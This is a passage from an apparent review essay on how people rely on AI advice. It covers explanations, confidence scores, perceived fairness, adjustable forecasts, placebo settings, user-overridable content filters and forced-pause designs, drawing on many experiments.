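| | Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 |
| | Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 |

In the tutoring experiment, written reasons lowered people's threshold for accepting advice but did not change their sensitivity. In the fact-checking experiment, sensitivity was about the same in all three groups. Of the participants who had no explanation, 83 per cent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had one. Many in those two groups seem to have read the explanation as a summary and skipped some of the documents. This did them no measurable harm, but it might have if the explanation had misrepresented its sources.

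Both language models are well behind the best systems of late 2026. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but it may also give more convincing reasons for the mistakes it still makes, so these results may not hold for current systems.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Some researchers reply that these experiments mostly tested the wrong kind of explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. People will sensibly skip an explanation and accept the answer if the explanation takes as much work to assess as the original problem, but over-reliance should fall if it makes checking much easier. Fok and Weld similarly argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Even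 a clear and accurate account of how the AI reasoned may not do that.

This account fits much of the evidence. In the credit experiment, people could catch the wrong data by comparing two entries, and more than 90 per cent in every group did. To catch the faulty logic, they had to work out for themselves whether the applicant would repay, and no explanation made that easier. The note about the unusual apartment worked because it told people where to look. In the tutoring experiment, a written reason raised the time people spent on each case from about 6 seconds to 11, but they had nothing new to check the reason against.

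Participants in Warren and colleagues' study could easily check claims because the documents were a click away on the same screen. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on links to outside sources. Participants also cited the evidence more often than anything else as a basis for their decisions. But every group had access to it, so the experiment does not show how much worse people would have done without it.

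Even better-designed explanations may not let people check every decision, because many tasks have no answer that anyone can look up at the time. A bank officer can verify that a past default belongs to the applicant, but not that the applicant will repay over the next five years. For predictions like that, an explanation can at most show that the inputs were correct and the reasoning plausible, and the prediction can still turn out to be wrong.

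### Confidence scores

A confidence score gives no reasons, but it can help people more than an explanation. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the AI is right, so that 70 per cent of the answers marked "70 per cent" are correct. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles and AI advice with confidence scores. Well-calibrated scores improved participants' accuracy by 20 per cent, while poorly calibrated scores improved it by only 2 per cent, which may have been chance.

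People tended to accept advice when the AI's confidence was high, even if the advice was wrong. When the confidence scores were low and poorly calibrated, they also rejected correct advice. They had no way of knowing which scores were reliable, so they used good and bad scores in much the same way, and whether this helped them depended on the quality of the scores.

The beer and book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment show why a good confidence score helps. For each kind of review, the AI classified 50 examples and got 42 right. It made only one error among the 25 on which it was most confident, and seven among the other 25. The more confident half therefore included 24 of the 42 right answers (57 per cent) but only one of the eight wrong ones (12.5 per cent).

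Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this difference into a change of belief:

odds that the answer is right, given the cue = odds before the cue × (how often the cue appears with right answers ÷ how often it appears with wrong answers)

Before a person saw the confidence score, the odds that the AI was right were 42 to 8, or 5.25 to 1. High confidence was about 4.6 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, so it raised the odds to 24 to 1. Low confidence lowered them to 18 to 7. Someone who saw the score could therefore follow the AI when its confidence was high and think harder when it was low. If she did this on the beer reviews, and judged 82 per cent of the low-confidence ones correctly by herself, she would score about 89 per cent overall. Participants who saw only the score did score 89 per cent, though the comparison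 is rough, because reviews that were hard for the AI may also have been hard for people.

The formula implies that a cue can calibrate reliance only if its frequency differs between right and wrong outputs. If it is equally common with both, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. People may still respond to such a cue, but this will change only how often they accept outputs.

In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the AI's certainty score was a cue of this kind. To separate the effects of certainty and correctness, they chose claims so that the AI was as likely to be wrong when its certainty was high as when it was low. Participants used 63 per cent of the high-certainty verdicts and 47 per cent of the low-certainty ones. Following the score could not help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones in this experiment, though it might have been reasonable in ordinary life.

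Calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful. An AI that is right 84 per cent of the time and always reports 84 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use the score to decide which answers to doubt. The score has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and users need to see a wide enough range of scores to notice the difference.

Many explanations do not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. For the law school questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote a short supporting argument for every possible answer, right or wrong, in the same style and at about the same length. A reader good at logic might have found the flaw in a bad argument, but anyone who judged it by how reasonable it sounded had little basis for rejecting it. A chatbot can also defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

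If the refusal letter cites the stranger's default, the loan applicant can tell that something is wrong, because a correct refusal would cite debts she remembers.

### Reasons and perceived fairness

Even when explanations don't help people find errors, they usually make decisions seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*) asked 4,250 people in Germany to read about three refusals by public authorities: an asylum seeker's request to move to another reception centre, a mother's application for a nursery place and a student's application for a master's degree. Some participants read that an official had made the decision, others that it was fully automated, and they all rated its fairness on a seven-point scale.

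People rated refusals with no reasons as the least fair. A reason specific to the case, such as that the chosen nurseries had no free places, raised the rating by about 0.8 points for human decisions and 1.2 points for automated ones. Without such a reason, people rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones, so the larger increase closed much of the gap.

Some participants read only that the authority had decided under the "applicable regulations", which is true of any lawful decision and gives the applicant nothing to check. This explanation still raised ratings by about 0.4 points for human decisions and 0.3 for automated ones. When an official had refused the university application, it raised ratings as much as a reason specific to the student. The vignettes did not indicate whether a refusal was correct.

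*There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022) found a similar rise with a real model that decided on loans. Four groups, 397 people in all, saw refusals with increasing amounts of information. The first group learned only that the company had refused the loan. The second also saw the factors behind the decision, the third also saw how those factors ranked in importance, and the fourth also saw what changes would have led to approval. Average ratings of informational fairness rose from 2.71 to 3.68 on a five-point scale, and ratings of trustworthiness rose from 3.01 to 3.51.

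The first of those ratings is partly factual, because people who received more information were right to say so. The higher ratings of trustworthiness are harder to justify, because the model was the same throughout and the researchers did not measure how fair it was. Its list of factors included the applicant's gender, ranked last in importance, and some participants objected to this. On average, though, those who saw the most information still trusted the system more than those who saw none.

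Researchers need a system with a known bias to test whether a reassuring explanation can make an unfair system look fair. In the 2023 preprint *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl asked 600 people to decide from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI advice on the 14 biographies. The advice was wrong six times, always in line with gender stereotypes. It labelled three women professors as teachers and three male schoolteachers as professors.

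Some participants saw job-related words highlighted, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", while others saw gendered words highlighted, such as "husband" or "wife". The highlights came from two models that gave identical advice on these biographies. People who saw the job-related words rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5, and those who saw the gendered words rated it at 2.54. The researchers did not ask a third group, which saw no highlighting, for ratings, so the experiment does not show whether highlighting job-related words raised perceived fairness compared with giving no explanation. It does show that changing which words are highlighted can shift the rating by about a point even when the AI's errors stay the same.

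People who rated the AI least fair overrode 52 per cent of its recommendations, while those who rated it fairest overrode 31 per cent. But neither kind of highlighting made people better at choosing which recommendations to override, and accuracy was between 57 and 60 per cent in all three groups.

Explanations that highlighted gendered words made the AI look worse but led to more equal treatment. People who saw them were more willing to reject the label "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was a teacher. Without highlighting, participants mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did men professors. The gap fell to 9.7 points when gendered words were highlighted, but grew when job-related words were highlighted.

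## Letting people change the AI's output, and controls that do nothing

Besides explaining an AI's output, designers can let people change it, by adjusting a forecast, overruling a recommendation or setting a filter. In experiments, having this control has usually made people more willing to use a model, and it has sometimes pleased them even when the controls did nothing. There is much less evidence that it helps them find the model's mistakes.

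### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People often prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published experiments in which some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, including bad ones. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

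Participants forgave a human's large errors more readily than a model's smaller ones. They thought algorithms were better at weighing information consistently, but people were better at learning from mistakes and noticing exceptions. Dietvorst and his co-authors concluded that people might dislike the rigidity of algorithms in particular, because they cannot step in when they suspect a forecast is wrong.

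Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). Their participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. *Algorithmic Appreciation or Aversion* (2023) also found appreciation overall among 451 people across three kinds of task, though people were averse to algorithms in some circumstances.

The two findings are compatible. In the 2015 experiments, people turned against the model after watching it fail, whereas the people Logg and her co-authors studied had not seen the algorithm fail. People's preference for the algorithm also weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's.

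Aversion and appreciation both describe how readily people accept an algorithm's output in general, so they are matters of threshold, not sensitivity.

### Forecasts that people could adjust

In their next paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test. They saw nine facts about each student. A statistical model based on thousands of other students used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

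Participants earned a $5 bonus if their own average error was no more than five percentiles, and the bonus fell by $1 for each additional five percentiles of error. Before they started, most had to choose between relying on the model and relying on themselves. One group could not change the model's forecasts if they chose it. Another could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and a third could change any ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount. The remaining participants did not have to choose. They saw every forecast and could use it however they wished.

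A second experiment repeated the test online with a different task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. A third used the maths test again and varied how far people could move each forecast. The online participants earned $1 plus a bonus of up to $0.60 or $0.50.

| Experiment | People | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose it when they could move each forecast slightly | Chose it when they could overrule 10 of 20 |
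|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths test, laboratory | 288 | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Maths test, online | 816 | 47% | 71% (by up to 10), 71% (by up to 5), 68% (by up to 2) | Not tested |

These results concern reliance, because participants' bonuses depended on their choice. When people could not change the model's forecasts, half or more of them rejected it, though it would have earned most of them a larger bonus. Many more people chose it when they could change the forecasts even slightly.

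Accuracy usually improved as well. In both maths experiments, every group that could change the forecasts made smaller errors on average than the group that could not. The results for airline passengers were weaker. People who could move each forecast by up to five ranks did slightly better than those who could move none, but the difference may have been due to chance. People who could overrule ten forecasts did no better.

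### Better adjustments or more use of the model

Accuracy could have risen because people corrected the model's mistakes, or because more people used a model that forecast better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues ran a fourth experiment that helps to separate these explanations. For the first ten forecasts of maths scores, they assigned 818 people either to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, to be able to move them by up to ten percentiles, or to be able to change them freely.

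Nobody in this stage could refuse to use the model, so any gain from adjusting its forecasts should have been visible, but there was none. People who had to accept the forecasts did best, those with limited power to adjust them came next, and those with complete freedom did worst. The difference between the best and worst groups was statistically significant.

Participants could choose a method for the next ten forecasts. Those who relied on their own judgment were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who changed the model's forecasts freely were off by 20.3. People who left the forecasts alone were off by 18.2, and people who moved them by up to ten percentiles were off by 17.9, a difference that could be due to chance. More careful people may have chosen different methods from less careful ones, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well each method works.

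They are still good enough for an estimate of where the gain in accuracy came from. A group's average error depends on how many of its members use the model:

average error = (share using the model × their error) + (share relying on themselves × their error)

In the online maths experiment, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. With the error figures above, the group's average error would be 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or about 21.5 percentiles. If the share using the model rose to 71 per cent but nobody changed a forecast, the error would fall to 20.0. If those 71 per cent also made adjustments as good as the ones in the fourth experiment, it would fall to 19.8. On this estimate, greater use of the model accounts for about 1.5 points of the 1.7-point fall in error.

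The results from the group that could move forecasts by only two percentiles are even clearer evidence. Participants in this group who chose the model moved its forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average. Even if every change had been in the right direction, the changes would have reduced the average error by at most 1.33 percentiles, and the model was typically off by 17.5.

People also seem to have adjusted forecasts to suit the range they were given. They moved forecasts by an average of 5.0 percentiles when the limit was ten, and by 2.6 when it was five. People who wanted to correct the same model by five percentiles might be expected to go close to the lower limit, so the smaller average suggests that many of them were not adjusting forecasts in proportion to the errors they saw.

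The option to overrule ten forecasts comes closest to a test of calibrated reliance, because people had to decide which forecasts to distrust. If they could identify the worst ones, they should have done very well. In the airline experiment, 77 per cent of people with this option used the model, compared with 47 per cent of those who could not change its forecasts, yet the two groups' average errors were about the same. This was partly because the few people with the option who turned the model down were unusually poor forecasters. But even those who used the model got mediocre results, since some made large changes that did not help.

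Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a replication with a newer kind of model. They offered 280 people a bonus of up to £5 to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. They told everyone that the model was off by about 80 bicycles on average.

| | Could not change forecasts | Could move them by up to 50 | Could change them freely |
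|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model | 51% | 74% | No choice offered |
| Average error, in bicycles | 128 | 110 | 100 |

Again, adjustable forecasts attracted more people to the model and reduced the average error. But everyone in the last group saw the model's forecasts, and they could have expected an average error of about 80 bicycles if they had submitted those forecasts unchanged. Their changes appear to have raised that error by about 20. Sele and Chugunova, whom Bohlen and colleagues cite, described a similar trade-off in the title of a 2024 paper on keeping a human in the loop: "Increasing uptake, but decreasing accuracy".

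Sixty-eight individuals did beat the model, and all but one had seen its forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's shortcomings. That may be true of a few, but the number is not evidence of it. At least 165 people saw the forecasts and could change them. Someone who makes small random changes will beat the model about half the time, so we would expect dozens of people to beat it even if nobody had any skill.

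Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather, the time of day and other factors. The charts had no significant effect on whether people chose the model (64 per cent with them and 60 per cent without) or on how accurate their predictions were. Letting people change forecasts therefore increased reliance more than showing them how the model worked.

### What people want from a small amount of control

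People were about as willing to use the model when they could move a forecast by two percentiles as when they could move it by ten, so the power to correct serious errors can't have attracted most of them. The journal version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) concludes that people wanted some control over the forecast rather than more control. The research does not establish why. People may like to share responsibility for the result, or may think a good model needs only a small correction.

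An organisation that wants its staff to use an accurate model can let them adjust its output within a narrow range. This gets most of the extra use and prevents the worst changes, but it also limits how far staff can correct a mistake. If a credit record wrongly includes a stranger's default and the applicant's score has dropped by 60 points, a loan officer who can move the score by only two points cannot put it right. The officer may still feel more comfortable using the model than before.

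How much people should be allowed to change a model's output depends on whether they have information the model lacks. In the forecasting experiments, participants had the same information as the model, so they could rarely improve on it. Dietvorst and colleagues contrast this with research by Fildes and colleagues on experts in supply-chain companies. Those experts' large changes improved forecasts but their small, unnecessary ones did not, so a tight limit on the size of changes would have allowed only the ones that didn't help.

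Contesting a decision often resembles the supply-chain case, because an applicant may know that the bank's data are wrong. She needs to be able to make a large change on specific grounds. None of the forecasting experiments gave participants such private knowledge, so the fact that they adjusted forecasts poorly is weak evidence against letting applicants correct their files.

Control also affected what people thought of the model after they learned how well they had done. In the fourth experiment, people who had been able to change the forecasts stayed about as satisfied and confident as before. Those who had used the forecasts unchanged became less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts were, if anything, more accurate. Later, 30 per cent of those who had been able to make changes chose to rely on the model alone, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not.

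Participants had good reason to stay calm, since the researchers had told them to expect sizeable errors, and it is reasonable to keep a steady opinion of an accurate model. But accuracy cannot explain why one group was calmer than the other. If the model had been poor, the same steadiness could have kept people using it for too long. Both models in these experiments forecast better than the participants did, and Dietvorst and colleagues say they cannot be sure that people would accept a much less accurate one on the same terms.

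### Control over how the model is built

People can also have a say before the model produces anything. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared outcome control with process control. Outcome control lets people influence how a model's predictions are used in the final decision, as in the experiments above. With process control, people influence how the model is made. In this study, they chose the factors it used or the type of algorithm that learned from the data.

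Cheng and Chouldechova repeated the test of outcome control with online workers and only partly confirmed the earlier results. They note that such findings are hard to reproduce, so the large effects in the first experiments may not be typical. Bohlen and colleagues later found a clear effect with a different task, so the original result was probably not a fluke.

Process control made people less averse to the model when they could choose the type of training algorithm, but not when they could change the model's inputs. Having both process and outcome control reduced aversion no more than having only one.

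This result is odd if people value control because it lets them apply what they know. Most people have some idea of which facts ought to matter in a prediction, but few could say why one training algorithm would do better than another. This kind of input control also differs from correcting one's own record. Participants were deciding which factors the model should consider for everyone, whereas a loan applicant who disputes a default is saying that a particular entry about her is false.

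### The illusion of control

The appeal of an adjustment that has almost no effect recalls an older idea in psychology. Langer (1975) argued in *The Illusion of Control* that people become too confident of winning a game of chance when it has features of a game of skill, such as choice, competition or active involvement.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best-known experiment. Langer sold $1 lottery tickets to 53 office workers. Each ticket was a card with a picture of a football player. About half of the workers chose their card, and the others were given one. Shortly before the draw, Langer asked how much they would sell their tickets for. The workers who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

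The price may have depended little on the perceived chance of winning. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that a worker who had chosen a card may have picked a favourite player, or may have feared regretting the sale if the ticket went on to win. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues that reported four failed attempts to repeat the result.

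Klusowski and her co-authors then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first, participants either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won a small prize if the computer drew one of them. Those who had chosen rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others at 5.45. Most of the later experiments with bets, harder odds and boxes of chocolates also found no effect of choosing.

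In a few experiments, people who had chosen one of several identical boxes gave it a slightly higher chance of containing the prize than people whose box was chosen by a computer. The difference came from some participants' existing belief that a particular box, perhaps the middle one, was more likely to win, not from choosing. They took that box and rated it highly when they could choose, but usually got a different box and rated it lower when the computer chose for them.

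*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. About 22 per cent rated the boxes' chances as unequal after choosing a box, and about 22 per cent did so after the computer assigned them one, compared with 21 per cent beforehand.

Clark and Wohl accept that choice alone does little, but defend part of Langer's theory. In real lotteries, people choose birthdays and other numbers that mean something to them, so choice may strengthen a belief that there is more to the game than chance. Langer also tested features other than choice. In one experiment, 64 per cent of people who learned their three lottery numbers over several days kept their ticket when offered one with better odds, compared with 32 per cent of people who learned them all at once.

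This history makes it risky to attribute the results with adjustable forecasts to an illusion of control. Participants in the forecasting experiments had real control, however slight, and choice without real control seldom makes people expect better results. In one experiment by Klusowski and colleagues, people bet more on a number they had chosen themselves, but only when the numbers had different odds, so that choosing could help. People can evidently tell real control from empty choice when they can see what the choice does, but many software settings do not let them see this.

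### Settings that do nothing

A placebo control is a setting or button that appears to change a system but does not have the stated effect. Clark and Wohl describe an example outside software, an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on panic. Some were given a dial and told it could lower the amount of gas. These patients felt less anxious and had fewer symptoms, although the dial did not change the amount of gas.

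The experiments on social media settings measured satisfaction, not reliance. A feed contains no single recommendation that is right or wrong, and researchers usually asked people only whether they liked the feed or felt in control of it.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, tested settings that were supposed to change the order or selection of posts in a feed. In an interview study and an online study, people were more satisfied with the feed when it had these settings, whether or not the settings worked. A slider labelled as a popularity control, which actually selected posts at random, raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, people often blamed themselves.

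That last finding matters more for contestability than the rise in satisfaction does. Someone who thinks she used a setting badly has no reason to report that it is broken. The company then receives no complaint and may conclude that the setting works.

A later experiment involving some of the same researchers found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for one minute. Some had a working popularity slider, some had a slider that showed random selections of posts, some had a button that only swapped the first two threads, and some had no setting. Another group got a randomly ordered feed with no setting, in case randomness itself made the feed more interesting.

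Hsu and colleagues estimated that having a setting raised satisfaction by about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a 96 per cent probability that the true increase was below 0.45. Fewer than a third of the people who had a slider used it, and satisfaction rose only among those who did. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent. Smaller follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users also found little overall effect.

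The design helped rule out some explanations. The swap button made people little or no happier with the feed, which suggests that clicking is not pleasant in itself. Random order did not make them happier either. People who had a slider but left it alone were no more satisfied than people who had none, so just having the option did not seem to be enough.

Hsu and colleagues favour the explanation that people expected the slider to improve the feed and judged the result accordingly. The experiment could not confirm this, because they did not ask people about their expectations, in case the question changed the answers. People also chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure.

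The 2018 effect may have been larger because the earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new posts, even when the slider worked at random. In the 2025 experiment, people could scroll down for more. Part of the apparent placebo effect may therefore have been a real benefit of seeing new posts, which the slider's label did not mention.

The effect was small, but people who used the fake slider were about as satisfied as people who used the real one. The company could not have learned from a satisfaction survey which group had a working control. The same is likely true of other settings whose effects people cannot check, such as one that is supposed to delete personal data.

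Explanations can be placebos too. Eiband and colleagues reported in 2019 that people trusted a nutrition app about as much when its explanations contained no real information as when they were genuine, though the study had only 30 participants. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, the refusal letters that cited only the "applicable regulations" had a similar effect on perceived fairness. In both cases, people received something that looked like a reason but contained nothing they could use to find an error.

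### Filters for hostile and offensive text

An offer of control can also make people more critical of what they see. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026), in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, showed all participants the same posts from an invented social media platform. Half first had the option to filter out toxic political content, and they were more satisfied with the platform than the other half.

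Yet the people who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who were not offered it did. Alqabandi and colleagues suggest that the offer raised expectations, so people looked at the posts more critically, or rated them harshly to "train" the algorithm. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw only positive posts rated them as more hostile than people who saw a mix of positive and negative ones did.

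The same offer improved opinions of the platform and worsened opinions of its posts, which complicates the idea that control simply makes people more content. Closer scrutiny is also not necessarily better judgement. The posts were identical, so the people who chose the filter had not seen more hostility than the others. They may have become better at noticing it, or may just have applied the word "hostile" more freely. To tell which, the researchers would have needed posts whose hostility they had established independently.

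*Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024), a pilot study, tested a filter that people really could override. Volunteers at Google DeepMind talked about identity with a chatbot based on Chinchilla, a language model far behind current ones. A separate program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be offensive. Such programs often rate harmless text as offensive, especially text by or about marginalised groups, so users may have good reason to overrule them.

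Each participant tried two versions of the system. The ordinary version blocked every reply that scored 0.35 or more and displayed a stock message instead. The other version automatically blocked only replies that scored 0.7 or more. When a reply scored between 0.35 and 0.7, participants could look at it and then decide whether the system should filter similar language in future.

Participants asked to see the blocked reply every time they had the option. When asked whether to change the filter for later messages, they agreed 68 per cent of the time. The filter then interrupted an average conversation 2.4 times, compared with 4.8 in the ordinary version. Among the 27 people whose answers the researchers analysed, the average usability rating rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100.

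But when people could override the filter, they felt less able to modify the chatbot's replies, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Chien and colleagues suggest that the override led people to expect more control than the chatbot gave them. They could release a blocked reply but could not rewrite it, and in two conversations the chatbot kept answering in Chinese whatever they asked. This working control therefore left people feeling less in control, the opposite of the placebo slider's effect on some people.

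The pilot recorded what people did as well as how they felt, so it comes closer to measuring reliance than the feed experiments do. Unblocking a reply overrides the filter, but the researchers did not establish which replies had been blocked by mistake. The high rate of overrides could therefore reflect good judgement of a poor filter or a general dislike of being filtered. The participants also came from internal groups interested in responsible AI, and may have been unusually curious about the blocked replies.

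## Asking people to look for faults in the AI's advice

People who can adjust or overrule an AI's output may still accept it without checking, so some researchers have tried designs that make people think before they accept advice, or that tell them to expect errors. Several of these designs led people to accept wrong advice less often, but most of those also led them to accept correct advice less often.

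### Forced pauses

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgement to make a person think it through. In medicine, it may be a checklist or a request to rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions with AI advice. Their 199 participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals.

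In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The forcing designs made people answer first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 per cent with the forcing designs.

Yet people chose the right ingredient about equally often overall, 56 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 57 per cent with forcing. These scores imply that forcing also made people reject more right advice, with acceptance falling from about 72 to 67 per cent. On these rough figures, people became more reluctant to accept advice but also somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rose from 0.2 to 0.5). At these rates, forcing reduces the number of correct answers if the AI is right more than about 79 per cent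 of the time.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Their trust was slightly lower, but that difference may have been due to chance. Among those who said they enjoyed hard thinking, forcing raised the share who found the best replacement despite wrong advice from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which may have been due to chance.

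These results combine all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from each other, so they are only weak evidence for deciding first in particular. Deciding first had the opposite effect in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o, a language model now well behind the best, had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final feedback, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to imagine that its most important step had failed, and some had to do both.

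None of these prompts significantly reduced over-reliance compared with no prompt. People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than those who imagined a failure, although participants considered imagining a failure more helpful. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. That contradicts the unadjusted figures, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either exercise. The prompts did not significantly increase the mental effort people reported.

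### Practice at finding a model's faults

Training could in principle teach people where a model tends to fail. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested this in *To Err Is AI!* with 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. An older kind of text classifier gave them advice that was right in eight cases out of ten, with the most influential words highlighted. Participants always gave their own answer before seeing the advice.

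Between two rounds of ten reviews, three of the four groups practised "debugging" the classifier on eight other reviews. They corrected misleading highlights, judged whether the advice was right, and then learned what they had missed. The fourth group worked on the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback.

After the practice, participants' accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent. When their first answer was wrong and the classifier was right, they switched to its answer 30 per cent of the time, down from 38 per cent. When their first answer was right and the classifier was wrong, they kept their answer 61 per cent of the time, down from 64 per cent.

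The published averages for accuracy and agreement imply that acceptance of right advice fell from about 72 to 68 per cent, while acceptance of wrong advice rose from about 53 to 58 per cent. Rounding makes the figures for wrong advice uncertain by a few points, but there is no sign of better judgement. It is unclear whether the debugging practice caused the decline, because the changes in the debugging groups did not differ significantly from those in the group without it.

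The choice of practice cases may have contributed. The classifier was wrong in half of them, but in only a fifth of the cases in the main task. Participants already underestimated the classifier, thinking it was right only about six times out of ten, so they needed more confidence in it. The group that saw its worst performances first became especially reluctant to switch to correct advice, doing so 29 per cent of the time instead of 43 per cent. Participants also rated the exercise as mentally demanding.

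Trust fell slightly after the practice, though not significantly. Honeycutt and colleagues reported in 2020 that giving feedback on a model's errors can lower people's trust in it. This counts against the idea that participation always increases trust. People who give feedback on errors have to pay attention to them, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could adjust forecasts without ever learning which ones were wrong. Lower trust doesn't improve calibration if people already underestimate the model, as He and colleagues' participants did.

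### Arguments against the AI's answer

An explanation usually supports the AI's answer, so a reader sees only one side. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) added the other side by showing people a second model that disagreed with the first. The 178 participants also judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The study used only reviews on which the two models disagreed. The first model was right on 12 out of 20 of these, compared with its normal accuracy of 87 per cent.

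One group saw the first model's verdict with the supporting words highlighted. Another also saw the second model's verdict and highlights. The second group followed the first model's wrong verdicts significantly less often, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. A third group saw evidence from the first model alone, both for and against its verdict, and relied on wrong verdicts more than the group that saw two models. The second group's lower reliance on wrong verdicts therefore seems to be due at least partly to the models' disagreement, not just to the additional highlighting.

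Reingold and colleagues argue that if people had merely become more reluctant to agree with the AI, their accuracy would have dropped. This argument would be good if the model had been much more accurate on these reviews. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, when advice is right 60 per cent of the time, rejecting it indiscriminately lowers accuracy by only two points for every ten-point fall in acceptance, and groups of about 45 people are too small to reveal such a loss reliably. If the advice were right 87 per cent of the time, the loss would be more than seven points.

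A later comparison with people who had no AI help also suggests a general reluctance to follow the AI. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, unaided people scored 0.12 for agreement with the model, and people who saw one explanation scored 0.34. Those who saw the dissenting explanation agreed with the model about as much as unaided people did. Accuracy was similar in all of these groups, at about 61 per cent without help. Participants who saw two conflicting opinions seem to have gone back to their own, and they reported the least trust in the AI.

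A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred view whether or not they believe it is wrong. An AI in that role would argue against every recommendation another AI made. A second model that disagrees only sometimes is different, because its disagreement suggests that the first model may be wrong. When Reingold and colleagues trained second models in the ordinary way, these disagreed with the first on about 28 of 320 test reviews on average. The first model was wrong on roughly 15 of those 28, but on only about 23 of the other 292, so someone who knew when the models disagreed would know which verdicts to check.

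An AI that always objects gives no such clue, so it could help only readers who can judge its arguments. Reingold and colleagues also showed how to produce dissent by retraining a model on a single review until its verdict flipped. This worked quickly for about 80 per cent of reviews, but they did not test such dissent on people.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people an alternative answer without using an opposing model. They showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small language model, with a short explanation of each. They used only questions where the model's confidence was low, on topics ranging from specialist knowledge to detecting deception.

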